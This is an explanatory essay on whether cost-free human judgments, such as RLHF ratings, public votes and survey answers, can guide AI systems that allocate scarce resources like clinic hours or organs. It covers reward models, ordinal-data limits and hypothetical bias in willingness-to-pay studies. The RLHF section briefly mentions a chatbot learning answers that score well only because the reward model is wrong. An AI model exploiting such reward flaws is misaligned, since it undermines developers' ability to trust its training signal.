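# Cost-free human judgments as a guide for AI systems that allocate scarce resources

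## How human judgments reach an AI system, and what they cost the people who give them

Companies that build AI chatbots use human judgments to shape how their models behave. Paid raters compare answers, members of the public vote on principles, and organisers occasionally gather several hundred people to discuss what AI should do. Almost all of these judgments are cost-free, meaning that the people who give them lose nothing, whatever they choose.

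Scarce-resource allocation means dividing something, such as kidneys, nursing hours or a grant budget, when there is too little to meet every claim. Whoever decides who receives it also decides who goes without. Anyone considering giving part of that work to an AI system needs to know where its priorities would come from, starting with how developers collect and use human judgments.

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

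The main route is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people are likely to prefer, judging by their earlier ratings. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is old but remains one of the fullest public descriptions. It explains how OpenAI turned GPT-3, a model that continued whatever text it received, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. Before the feedback stage, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to some 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them.

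In the simplest kind of comparison, a rater sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Ouyang and colleagues sped this up by showing raters four to nine answers at once and asking for a ranking. Each ranking contains several pairs (36 for nine answers), so 33,000 prompts yielded roughly 330,000 comparisons.

Developers then use human ratings to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Training adjusts the scores until the answers raters preferred tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. Under the Bradley-Terry model, which links scores to choices, raters should prefer an answer that scores one point higher than another about 73% of the time.

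In the last stage, the chatbot answers new prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person rates these answers, and the 31,000 prompts that OpenAI used had no human labels. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model helps keep the chatbot from learning answers that score well only because the reward model is wrong.

Much of what a rater might have meant never reaches the AI system. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that the "chosen" answer is only better than the alternatives on the screen; every answer shown may have been wrong. Raters for one early project at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, marked on an eight-point scale which of two answers they preferred and how strongly, but the reward model learned only from which one they preferred.

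It is hard to tell how closely today's laboratories follow the 2022 recipe. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train directly on the pairs. Many use ratings from another AI model alongside human ones, and Lambert writes that nobody outside the companies knows the balance between the two in the latest models. The outline above therefore explains the general method but isn't a reliable description of any current product.

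### Votes and assemblies

A public constitution is a list of principles drawn from public votes and used to train an AI model. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 1,002 American adults vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements such as "AI should be respectful". They kept the statements that groups with differing opinions supported, and reworded each as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that". An AI model then compares answers using those instructions, a job that people do in RLHF.

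An alignment assembly is an exercise in which members of the public discuss or vote on how AI should behave. The organiser chooses which decision it hopes to influence, whom to convene, what to ask and which tools to use, then gives the result to a company or a government. The Collective Intelligence Project concedes in *Alignment Assemblies* (2023), a review of its first nine months of running them, that most such exercises, including its own, are advisory and create little accountability.

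### Cost, consequence and trade-off

People who distrust these methods often call the answers "cheap" or "not real". That complaint can mean at least three things, and one can be true without the others.

"Cost-free" can mean that the person loses no money, time or anything else of value *because of which option they picked*. An hour spent on a survey is a cost of taking part and doesn't count here, because it is the same hour whichever box the respondent ticks.

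"Cost-free" can also mean that nothing happens as a result of the judgment. A consequential choice, by contrast, has some known chance of being carried out, for the chooser or for others. Many cost-free judgments have some effect without meeting that definition. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people about how its models should behave and changed its Model Spec, the document that sets out intended behaviour, in response to some of the disagreements it found. But a respondent could not tell how likely her own answer was to change anything, so the answers were not consequential choices in the strict sense.

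"Cost-free" can also mean that the question leaves out what must be given up. In a trade-off-explicit question, choosing more of one thing visibly means less of another. Engaged California, an online platform run by the state, asks such questions. The Los Angeles Times' *Can California's new online platform help rebuild democracy?* (2026), an opinion piece that favours the programme, gives "protect existing jobs or accelerate retraining?" as an example from the platform's round on AI and the economy. A retired respondent can answer that question carefully and still have nothing to lose from either choice.

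The three properties are not fully independent. An answer that costs the chooser something has at least that cost as a consequence. But an answer can also have consequences without costing the chooser anything. For example, a committee member who moves money from one clinic to another changes other people's lives but may use neither clinic. The trade-off can be shown whether or not the answer has consequences or costs the chooser anything.

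Some real cases are hard to classify as cost-free or costly. In an earlier round on Engaged California, more than 900 people affected by the 2025 Los Angeles fires weighed 19 policy options, and the opinion piece reports that their plan now shapes rebuilding standards. A resident who backed stricter standards may one day pay more for a new house. But as one of more than 900 participants, she hardly changed the odds of that, so her answer cost her close to nothing even though the policy may be expensive.

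The table classifies five instruments by these properties, as researchers and developers usually use them. In the last one, an experimenter might ask a participant to make several decisions, such as whether to keep £10 or put it towards a stranger's treatment, then pick one at random and carry it out.

| Instrument | Does the answer cost the person who gives it? | Does it have consequences for anyone? | Does the question show what must be given up? |
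|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise rating of two chatbot answers | No | Yes, but diffuse: it nudges a model that other people will use | Rarely, and then only one quality of the text against another |
| Agree/disagree vote on a principle | No | Possibly, if a developer adopts the principle | No; a voter can agree with everything |
| Hypothetical choice between two patients | No | No | Yes |
| Fixed-budget task, such as dividing 100 points among several uses | No, unless the budget is the person's own | Only if somebody has undertaken to act on the result | Yes |
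| Paid choice that may be carried out | Yes, where the person would otherwise keep the money | Yes, with a known chance | Yes |

The entries in a row of the table can change depending on how people use the answers. For example, the hypothetical choice between patients would have consequences once a hospital trained an allocation system on it, and the people who had answered might never find out.

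The entry for pairwise ratings also needs a qualification, because raters do face trade-offs. Ouyang and colleagues' instructions to their contractors asked for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and warned that these aims can conflict. The team told raters to put helpfulness first for the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first for the final evaluations. The raters were therefore trading off qualities of a text, on terms the researchers had set in advance. They also knew little about consequences, since they could not see where an answer would end up. The team dropped a question about whether an output was "potentially harmful" because answering it took too much speculation about later use.

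Collecting more detailed judgments does not by itself make them costly to give. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) gathered a crowd's rankings of chatbot answers together with explicit criteria that explain them. The criteria add useful information because they let a reader inspect why the crowd preferred one answer to another, but it still costs a participant nothing to list a criterion and call it important.

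### What raters' pay does and does not buy

Raters' judgments can be called cost-free even though raters are paid, because the money normally pays for their time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier project in which people compared summaries of online posts, the researchers paid raters by the hour, regardless of how many comparisons they completed. The contractors for *WebGPT* (2021), a question-answering system that could browse the web, also earned an hourly wage. Huang and colleagues paid the raters who compared their finished models at least $15.50 an hour. None of these arrangements tied a rater's pay to which answer the rater preferred.

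Raters' answers can sometimes affect their pay. The researchers studying summaries kept raters who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough, and fired the lowest performers, so a rater whose taste differed sharply from theirs could lose the work. Some schemes attach money to particular answers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) reports an experiment in which 90 annotators each received nine tasks, including two hidden check questions with known answers. Annotators who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. They were also more accurate on the remaining tasks, which suggests that the check questions identify careful workers.

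Preferences, though, usually can't be checked against a known answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, therefore propose judging annotators by how consistent they are with themselves. In their model, each label is either considered or a coin flip, and annotators would rather avoid the effort of labelling carefully. A bonus tied to consistency makes that effort worthwhile there.

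Reading two answers closely takes the same effort whichever one the annotator then picks. Bonuses of this kind can make annotators more careful, but they don't require a person who says that one patient should come before another to give up anything for that patient's sake, and she doesn't learn from them what the other patient loses.

### Why allocation is the hard case

For most of what chatbots do, none of this need matter much. A chatbot can often be both polite and accurate, and a good answer for one user takes almost nothing away from other users. The training method fits that situation. In the set-up that Ouyang and colleagues describe, the chatbot receives one prompt, gives one answer and collects one score, and then the episode ends. The score $r(x, y)$ depends only on the prompt $x$ and the answer $y$, so it doesn't account for what other people asked for or what is left to give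 them.

In an allocation problem that missing term is the whole difficulty. If $n$ people make claims on a stock of size $B$, and person $i$ receives $a_i$, then any workable decision must satisfy

$$a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_n \le B.$$

Suppose a clinic has ten hours of physiotherapy this week and fifteen patients who would each benefit from an hour. A rater sees one patient at a time, with one reply that grants the hour and one that politely refuses it. She may well prefer the first reply every time. Each judgment is sensible, but following all fifteen would take fifteen hours, and she never compares one patient with another.

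Physiotherapy time can be divided as a compromise, with fifteen patients getting forty minutes each, but a kidney can go to only one patient. Ouyang and colleagues told their evaluators to rank the more truthful and harmless answer higher in most cases, and to be especially slow to depart from that in high-stakes domains such as loan applications and medical advice. These instructions work for ordinary text but offer little help when two patients need the same organ, because every available answer harms someone.

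A developer could fix part of this problem while still using RLHF by putting all fifteen patients into a single prompt, writing out two complete timetables, and asking raters which is fairer. The question would then be trade-off-explicit, and the reward model would learn from choices in which someone visibly goes without. The raters would still lose nothing by their answers, and nobody else would either unless the clinic had agreed to use the result.

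Can judgments that cost people nothing guide an AI system that allocates scarce resources? Where they fall short, is it enough to show people the trade-off, or must their choices also be carried out, perhaps at their own expense?

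## What comparisons without trade-offs can and cannot reveal

A hypothetical clinic has 100 spare staff hours a week and wants an AI system to schedule them as local people would wish. It asks residents to vote "agree" or "disagree" on three principles, much as Huang and colleagues did for their public constitution. Each principle wins 90% agreement. The three would take 60, 50 and 40 hours a week to carry out, a total of 150, which is 50 more than the clinic has.

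Two towns, Ashby and Barton, could both return these votes. In each town, the same 90% of residents agree with all three principles and the other 10% reject all three. The clinic sees only the votes, not the last two columns of the table, which show how much each principle is worth to a supporter on a scale where 9 is worth three times as much as 3.

| Principle | Staff hours | Agreement in both towns | Value to an Ashby supporter | Value to a Barton supporter |
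|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return calls about worsening symptoms the same day | 60 | 90% | 9 | 3 |
| Provide an interpreter for everyone who needs one | 50 | 90% | 3 | 9 |
| Phone every patient after a hospital stay | 40 | 90% | 4 | 4 |

Callbacks and interpreters together would take 110 hours, so the two plans worth considering are callbacks with follow-up calls (100 hours) and interpreters with follow-up calls (90 hours). Every supporter in Ashby values the callback plan at 13 and the interpreter plan at 7, while every supporter in Barton values the callback plan at 7 and the interpreter plan at 13. A system that works from the votes has to choose the same plan for both towns, so in one town it will choose the plan that nine in ten residents value less. Polling more people wouldn't help, because the percentages are already exact.

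### Why more comparisons do not help

The votes are ordinal data, which record which option a person prefers but not how strongly. Cardinal data also record the strength of the preference, on a scale where a one-point difference means the same thing everywhere. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that a developer who trains a language model on ordinal data alone is in the same position as the clinic.

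In their set-up, a model $\pi$ assigns a probability to each possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The developer has a preference over whole models, written $\succsim$, but can choose only from a feasible set $\mathcal{F}$, roughly the models that training can reach without moving too far from the starting point. Like the clinic's 100 hours, this limit means that a better answer to one prompt may require a worse answer to another. The ordinal data consist of $N$ records, each containing a prompt, two answers and which answer the developer prefers.

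By Theorem 4.1, for any $N$, no algorithm working from such records can return the developer's most preferred feasible model for every feasible set and every preference.

The proof uses a feasible set of just two models, which differ on only two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to prompt $x_1$, and model 2 gives the better answer to prompt $x_2$. Two developers agree about which answer is better on every prompt, but one prefers model 1 overall because they think $x_1$ matters more, while the other prefers model 2 because they think $x_2$ matters more. Since they agree on every prompt, they produce identical records, so the algorithm must return the same model to both, and one of them gets the model they did not prefer.

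Whitfill and Slocum illustrate this with three prompts. One model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while a second model improves the other two answers by 0.2 each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, although the first is far more valuable. They also looked for such trade-offs in practice by tracking 100 held-out examples through one training run on preference pairs. Average error fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher error than they started with. This was only one run, and a training error isn't the same as a bad answer, but the result suggests that training makes some answers worse in order to improve others.

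The theorem rules out a guarantee that an algorithm will choose correctly, but it doesn't establish how often the algorithm will choose wrongly or how much value will be lost when it does. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) prove a stronger result about the size of the loss in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*. They treat a pretrained model as a collection of $m$ strategies for answering, and training as learning which strategy to use for which query. They show that even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, every training algorithm has some objective for which the best model it could have produced is worth at least of the order of $\sqrt{m}$ times as much as the one it does produce. This ratio, which voting theorists call distortion, is 13/7, or nearly 2, in the clinic example for whichever town gets the wrong plan.

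Their smallest example shows where the loss comes from. With one choice of numbers, a strategy that gives the best answer to two queries and a worthless answer to a third earns 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. Another strategy comes second on all three queries but earns 0.9 each time, for a total of 2.7. Earlier researchers showed that standard RLHF is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that awards points by rank. The Borda count picks the strategy that earns 2. A health service could similarly lose a good general programme because nobody ranked it first.

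These are worst cases. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that the same comparison data can come from populations with fundamentally different preferences, so nobody can identify the best option exactly, but a system may still do approximately well. How well depends on how unequal the stakes are. If all three of the clinic's principles were worth about the same to everyone, choosing the wrong plan would hardly matter. In allocation the stakes are often very unequal, and nobody can tell from the votes when they are.

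The problem, though, lies in which comparisons people are asked to make, not in ordinal data as such. In Whitfill and Slocum's records, a person always compares two answers to the *same* prompt. If the developer in their proof could compare the two models directly, a single ordinal answer would be enough to choose between them. Likewise, the clinic could ask "callbacks or interpreters?" and the two towns would give opposite answers. That question makes the trade-off explicit, and it works here without any measure of how strong the preferences are.

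A ranking doesn't always settle the choice. If callbacks needed 70 hours instead of 60, the clinic would have to choose between callbacks alone and the other two principles together. An Ashby resident ranks callbacks above follow-up calls, and follow-up calls above interpreters. If she valued them at 9, 4 and 3, she would choose callbacks alone (9 against 7). If she valued them at 9, 6 and 5, her ranking would be the same, but she would choose the other two (11 against 9). The clinic could ask about those two packages directly, but 20 principles can form more than a million packages. Knowing the strength of each preference lets a planner work out the value of a package that nobody has voted on.

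### Reading strength from how often an option wins

RLHF developers do get numbers out of comparisons, usually through the Bradley-Terry model. Its formula for the probability $p$ that a rater prefers answer $y_2$ to answer $y_1$ is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}},$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score. Turning the formula round gives the gap in scores from the win rate:

$$r(x,y_2) - r(x,y_1) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

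An answer that wins half the time has no lead, one that wins 90% of the time leads by 2.2 points, and one that wins 99% of the time leads by 4.6. Reading the clinic's votes this way would give every principle a score of 2.2 in both towns, and the callback plan would tie with the interpreter plan.

Whitfill and Slocum object that the win rate can be a poor guide to importance. Nearly every rater will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to an otherwise identical answer with one. Nearly every rater will also prefer an answer with accurate health information to one with dangerously wrong medical advice. The win rates are the same, so the formula gives the same gap, although the second improvement might save a life. In both cases the win rate reflects how easily raters can tell which answer is better.

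They also object that, in practice, a dataset typically contains only one comparison of any given pair of answers, so there is no win rate to observe. The reward model has to estimate the strength of a preference from similar pairs, so its estimates depend on how well it generalises.

There is a serious reply to all this. The proof of Theorem 4.1 treats each preference as fixed, as if a person would give the same answer every time. Real people waver, and they waver more when two options are close. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, describe this as one of the most robust findings in psychology, one that holds for judgments of brightness and loudness as well as for matters of taste such as favourite colours. Economists capture it in random utility models. On each occasion an option's appeal is its underlying value $u$ plus a random disturbance $\varepsilon$, and the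 person picks whichever option has more appeal at that moment:

$$P(x \text{ chosen over } y) = P\big(\varepsilon_y - \varepsilon_x < u(x) - u(y)\big).$$

Bradley-Terry is the special case in which the difference between the disturbances has a logistic distribution. Under such a model, the two developers in the proof would produce different data, because each would choose more consistently on the prompt that mattered more to her.

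Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that a rater who never makes a mistake reveals only the order of the options, even with infinite data, while one whose mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry curve also reveals the size of the gaps in value between them. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) show in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that comparisons are enough to find a nearly optimal policy, with little or no added difficulty over standard RL, if the learner knows the link function, the curve that connects a gap in value to the probability of a choice.

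So variation in people's choices can carry information about strength, but only under conditions that are hard to meet in allocation.

The learner must know the link function in advance. Wang and colleagues prove that without it the best policy can be impossible to determine, even when there are only two candidate link functions. *Sign-SZPO*, a method published in 2025, does not need the link function, but it estimates only which of two policies has the higher value, not by how much. The learner cannot find the link function by studying choices more closely, because fitting it would require the underlying values, which nobody observes. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite a case in which the same data set supported different theories of choice, depending on whether the analysts assumed that the random disturbance was equally large throughout.

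The curve must also have the right shape. Zhao and colleagues consider a version of Bradley-Terry in which the chance of choosing an option is its share of the total value, $u_1/(u_1+u_2)$. An option worth 2 is then chosen over an option worth 1 two-thirds of the time, and so is an option worth 200 over one worth 100. Multiplying all the values on one query by a hundred doesn't change the choice probabilities, so the choices can't reveal that this query matters a hundred times as much. Under this version the worst-case loss is even larger and grows in proportion to $m$.

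Near-unanimous choices make gaps hard to measure even when the curve is known and logistic. Wang and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the curve keeps rising, and the number of comparisons it requires grows with the inverse square of the smallest slope. The logistic curve is about 25 times flatter at a 99% win rate than at 50%, and the spelling mistake and the dangerous medical advice both lie on this flat part. Win rates of 99% and 99.9% imply gaps of 4.6 and 6.9, but it takes thousands of answers to tell them apart.

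The condition that most undermines the use of public votes is that variation in choices must come from weak preferences. In the clinic example, nobody in the towns wavers, so the 10% who disagree show how many people object but not how much the supporters care. Likewise, when a developer pools ratings from many people, a 90% win rate may mean that nine raters in ten are certain and the tenth is equally certain of the opposite.

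Pooling can even hide which option has the higher average value. Suppose that 60% of residents prefer longer opening hours to interpreters by 1 point, while the other 40% prefer interpreters by 4 points. Longer hours win the vote, but interpreters have the higher average value, by 1 point per resident. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that this can happen whenever the disturbances are lopsided. Inferring a higher average value from a majority therefore requires an assumption about the shape of the disturbances, which the votes cannot confirm.

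They propose looking at how long people take to choose, since people tend to decide faster when one option is much better than the other. If $x$ wins more than half the time and choices of $y$ aren't much faster than choices of $x$, then $x$ has the higher underlying value, however the noise in choices is distributed. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea to train reward models. Because some raters are quicker than others, it compares times only within similar groups, such as one rater's own answers. In tests with simulated raters, the method matched a standard Bradley-Terry model with 61% to 83% as much data. But speed, like the win rate, may not reflect how important a choice is. A rater can spot a spelling mistake in a second and may need several minutes to check a drug dose, even though the dose matters more.

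### Asking for the strength directly

The alternative is to ask people how strongly they feel. Many datasets already partly do this by letting raters mark one answer as "slightly better" or "much better", though developers often discard these grades, as Anthropic once did with its eight-point scale. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes a training method that uses the grades by learning cut-off points between them on the reward scale. The method predicts a rater's grade to within one step about 85% of the time. However, the grades are still ordinal. "Much better" is a bigger improvement than "slightly better", but an allocator also needs to know whether it is worth three small improvements or thirty, and the labels don't provide that information.

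Whitfill and Slocum therefore ask for willingness to pay, which is the most money a person would give up to get an improvement. For each prompt $x_i$ a labeller states an amount $w_i$ for moving from the worse answer $y_i$ to the better answer $y_i'$. The developer then fits a reward function to those amounts by minimising

$$\sum_i \big(r(x_i,y_i') - r(x_i,y_i) - w_i\big)^2$$

and chooses the feasible model with the highest average reward. Theorem 4.2 is that, with enough data, this procedure always selects the most preferred feasible model.

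This is because each stated amount equals the true difference in value between two answers. When every difference is known, the fitted function matches the true one apart from a constant for each prompt. Every model has to answer every prompt, so the constant adds the same amount to each model's total and doesn't change their order. In the clinic, if an Ashby supporter would pay £90 for callbacks, £30 for interpreters and £40 for follow-up calls, the planner can add up the value of any package and compare it with any other.

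The theorem assumes, among other things, that utility is linear in money, so that an extra pound is worth the same to a person however much she has already spent. This is roughly true for a few pounds' worth of better chatbot answers. It is much less plausible for a kidney or a year of nursing care, where the most a person would pay may be everything she has, and that maximum could be the same for two treatments of very different value.

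The data must also cover every prompt and every pair of possible answers. No real dataset comes close, so the reward model has to extrapolate most of the values from its training examples. Scarcity makes this worse, because the hard cases are often combinations of circumstances that nobody has labelled.

Both theorems also assume that the value of a good answer to one prompt doesn't depend on the answers to the others, which lets the planner add up the values. The assumption may fail in the clinic, where a follow-up call is probably worth less to a patient who can already count on a same-day callback.

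Lotteries can also measure how strongly people prefer one thing to another, without using money. Skalse and colleagues point to the long-established result that choices between lotteries determine a person's values up to the choice of zero and unit. If a Barton resident is indifferent between callbacks for certain and a one-in-three chance of interpreters, then callbacks are worth a third as much to her as interpreters. Each answer only ranks two options, and the odds at which she is indifferent measure the strength of her preference. But the method requires people to reason consistently about probabilities.

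Not every answer needs a number attached. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting result in which a few cardinal answers, growing only with the square of the logarithm of $m$, keep the worst-case loss below a fixed multiple. Flagging especially bad answers might provide some of this cardinal information. Zhao and colleagues leave open how to design such questions so that the replies track real value.

### Whose strength of preference?

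Whitfill and Slocum prove both of their theorems for a single developer's preference and state that they are not trying to combine the preferences of different people. A chatbot company might accept that limit, but a clinic can't, because its patients compete for the same hours.

Suppose that Ashby and Barton merge and share one clinic. Half the supporters now care most about callbacks and half about interpreters. Ashby's residents are richer. They would each pay £90 for callbacks and £30 for interpreters, while Barton's would each pay £45 for interpreters and £15 for callbacks. For each pair of residents, one from Ashby and one from Barton, the offers total £105 for callbacks and £75 for interpreters, so the callback plan wins. But Barton's residents may need interpreters just as badly as Ashby's need callbacks, and offer half as much only because they have half the money. We can't tell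 from the offers whether this is the reason or whether Barton's residents care half as much.

When Whitfill and Slocum combine amounts from several labellers, they divide each labeller's figures by that labeller's own standard deviation, a measure of how widely the figures spread. This doesn't change any one person's ranking of models, because all her values are divided by the same number. But when a planner adds up several people's values, dividing each person's by a different number changes the result. In the merged town, rescaling would produce a tie between callbacks and interpreters even if Barton's residents really did care half as much, because it gives everyone the same spread. If the ballot contained only two principles, the gap between them would be the same size for every resident after rescaling, so adding up the gaps would amount to counting votes.

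Choosing between raw amounts and rescaled ones is therefore an ethical decision about how much each person's claims should count. The planner still has to make that decision, even with more precise data from each person. Zhao and colleagues also separate these two problems. They report earlier work showing that disagreement between labellers causes additional losses, but their own result holds even when all labellers agree.

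Neither theorem is about whether people answer sincerely. Theorem 4.1 would hold even if every rater were honest and the choices had real consequences. If the clinic promised to send each patient whichever reply the rater picked, the rater would have good reason to choose carefully, but the record would still show only which reply she preferred. Theorem 4.2 assumes sincerity, since it treats each stated amount as the true one, but Whitfill and Slocum's labellers never had to pay the amounts they named.

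A price can therefore put different improvements on one scale, and an imaginary price can do this as well as a real one. A price can also give people a reason to say truthfully how much they value an improvement, but only if they might have to pay. Hypothetical bias is the difference between people's answers when payment is imaginary and when it is real, and only experiments can measure it.

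## Experiments that compare hypothetical answers with real choices

A woman who says in a survey that she would give £50 to restore a wetland loses nothing by saying so. If a collector then asks her for the £50, giving it means she can't spend it on something else. Economists have compared hypothetical answers with real choices since the early 1970s, often because a government wanted to value something with no market price, such as a clean beach or a healthy forest.

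There are plausible reasons to expect hypothetical answers to differ from real choices. Survey respondents don't have to stay within a budget, as Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020) point out in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, so they can name sums they couldn't afford. Saying yes to a good cause makes people look good, and in a survey they can do it without giving any money. Working out what £50 is worth to you takes effort, and respondents lose nothing by answering carelessly. Some people may also deliberately misstate their answers, for instance by naming a low figure if they suspect that the survey will influence shop prices. These reasons don't all bias answers in the same direction, and Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005) complain in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* that no comprehensive theory of the gap exists.

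### When a survey answer counts for something

Carson and Groves (2007), in *Incentive and informational properties of preference questions*, ask how a rational person would answer a survey. They call a question consequential if the respondent thinks the results might influence what an agency does and cares about what it does. She then has a reason to use her answer to get the outcome she wants. If she thinks nobody will act on the survey, or doesn't care what the agency does, all answers are equally good for her, and economic theory can't predict which one she will give.

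This requirement is looser than the one for a consequential choice, which must have a known chance of being carried out. A respondent to OpenAI's survey on model behaviour could meet it just by believing that the company might listen. A contractor paid by the hour to compare two poems may believe that her ratings will affect a model but not care how.

Even a consequential question does not guarantee an honest answer. Suppose a trust asks whether people would donate £20 towards a nature reserve. Anyone who wants the reserve has a reason to say yes, because that may get the appeal started, and then to keep the £20 and let others pay. A yes/no vote on a tax that everyone would have to pay removes that incentive. Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and Replication of Split-Sample Hypothesis Tests*, restate the usual view that such a vote gives people a reason to answer truthfully,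 provided that payment is compulsory and the survey is consequential.

In *Consequentiality*, Carson, Groves and List (2014) tested the theory in a field experiment where people voted on whether to provide a public good, and found that the votes were consistent with its predictions. They conclude that the many experiments that asked inconsequential questions are of doubtful relevance to surveys that respondents expect to have consequences. This is a serious objection to much of the evidence below, but it should reassure AI developers less, because their raters may have no stake in the result.

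### How large the gap is

In a typical experiment, researchers offer people a good for real money and ask the same people, or a similar group, what they would pay if the offer were real. They divide the average stated amount by the average real one. A ratio of 1 means no hypothetical bias, and a ratio of 2 means people said they would pay twice what they did pay. Penn (2017), in *Environmental Values, Stated Preferences, and Hypothetical Bias*, counts a choice as real if it had some chance of binding the chooser.

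Four meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, give the best overall picture. The oldest is *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?* by List and Gallet (2001). Murphy and colleagues later applied stricter criteria, including only studies that used the same method to obtain the hypothetical and real amounts. Penn and Hu (2018) included the widest range of studies in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, and Penn's dissertation contains a fuller version of their analysis. Schmidt and Bijmolt looked only at consumer goods.

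| Meta-analysis | Size | Goods | Average ratio | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet | 29 studies | Private and public | About 3 | – |
| Murphy and colleagues | 28 studies, 83 comparisons | Private and public | 2.60 | 1.35 |
| Penn and Hu | 132 studies (131 in the published abstract), 908 comparisons | Private and public | 2.29 | 1.39 |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 77 studies, 115 comparisons | Private only | 1.21 | – |

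A few very large ratios of hypothetical to real values pull the average well above the median. In Murphy and colleagues' data, the ten largest ratios average 10.3, while the other 73 average 1.54. Half of all the ratios fall between 0.85 and 1.50, so in many comparisons people hardly exaggerated, and in some they understated. Penn and Hu's collection shows the same pattern. Where researchers had not tried to correct the bias, about a quarter of the ratios lay between 0.81 and 1.20, and roughly another quarter between 1.21 and 1.60. Ohio State University's report on the study, *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (Crane, 2018), used the average for its "twice". The median comparison showed an overstatement of 39%.

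Murphy and colleagues found no systematic pattern in the large ratios and warn against dismissing them as outliers. The median alone is not enough, because someone who runs a single survey doesn't know whether it will produce a ratio near 1, like many surveys, or one of the rarer ratios of 10.

The gap depends partly on who benefits. A private good, such as a box of chocolates, goes to the buyer, while a public good, such as cleaner air, goes to everyone. List and Gallet found a smaller gap for private goods. Murphy and colleagues found the same when they reanalyzed List and Gallet's data, but in their own data the result appeared under some statistical models and not others. With a much larger sample, Penn and Hu found ratios 85% higher for public goods than for private ones, other things equal, or 65% higher after they dropped the most extreme 5% of comparisons. Schmidt and Bijmolt's figure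 of 21% for consumer goods is consistent with this pattern, though they also averaged the ratios differently.

Exaggeration may not explain all of that extra gap, since people asked for real donations can let others pay.

 The real payment may then understate what the good is worth to them, and the ratio alone can't separate the two effects.

The gap between stated values and real payments also grows with the sum of money, which Murphy and colleagues call their primary finding. In their simplest model, a stated value of $7.18 corresponds to a real payment of $3.89 (a ratio of 1.84), and $26.55 corresponds to $10.24 (a ratio of 2.59). Elsewhere in the article they put the ratio at about 1 for a stated $10 and 2 for a stated $32.50, which doesn't fit those figures (their published equation gives about 2 at $10). So the evidence that the gap grows is stronger than the evidence for how much it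 grows. Schmidt and Bijmolt also found a larger gap for more expensive products. They had predicted this because a budget is more likely to stop someone from buying a car than a chocolate bar.

The meta-analyses disagree more about how to ask the question. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose among options than when they named a figure. They suggest that a choice makes the alternatives explicit, which encourages people to think about trade-offs. Penn and Hu also found less bias in choice experiments. But Schmidt and Bijmolt found that, for consumer goods, methods that infer a price from choices among products overstated real payments by 10 percentage points more than direct questions did. Showing people the trade-off may help, but it doesn't reliably eliminate the bias.

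Most of this evidence concerns paying to gain something. An allocator may also need to know what people would accept for losing something, such as a local clinic. List and Gallet found a larger gap between hypothetical and real answers to such questions, but Murphy and colleagues traced that result to two extreme values from a single study. Penn and Hu (2021) report in *The Extent of Hypothetical Bias in Willingness to Accept* that most studies of this kind show no bias or a milder one. In their own field experiment, sellers asked statistically indistinguishable prices for a container of honey in real and hypothetical sales.

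### Attempts to correct the answers

Researchers have tried to shrink the gap between hypothetical answers and real choices without making anyone pay. One method, "cheap talk", warns respondents that people usually exaggerate and asks them not to. Another asks respondents afterwards how certain they are of their answers. Crane reports that in Penn and Hu's analysis, cheap talk reduced the gap by 41%, certainty questions by 99%, and messages stressing that honest answers matter by 95%. In the nine studies Murphy and colleagues examined that reported results both with and without a correction, the median ratio of hypothetical to real values was 2.66 without it and 1.18 with it.

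These are encouraging numbers, but I wouldn't expect every new survey to match them.

Penn's field survey on donations for butterfly conservation in Kentucky found that telling people beforehand that their answers would count may have made the bias worse. Asking people afterwards whether they had believed this, and dropping those who hadn't, worked better. That remedy is awkward for a public body, because the people it excludes for doubting that anyone will listen may be those the body has served badly. Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, found that cheap talk works better alongside a reminder of the respondent's budget or of other things the money could buy.

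### Unpaid prices for chatbot answers

Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers how much they would pay for better chatbot answers, but did not charge them those amounts, though they would have preferred to. In an appendix, they defend this choice by citing Murphy and colleagues for a "frequent finding" that hypothetical and real payments are "not majorly dissimilar".

The citation partly supports them. Murphy and colleagues argue that the bias may be less serious than people often think, and their median ratio of 1.35 is modest. A better chatbot answer is also a cheap private good, and the gap tends to be small for such goods. But they also report an average ratio of 2.60, a group of very large ratios that nobody could explain, and a gap that widens as the amounts rise. "Often similar for small purchases" would be a fairer summary, and it wouldn't apply to organs or nursing care.

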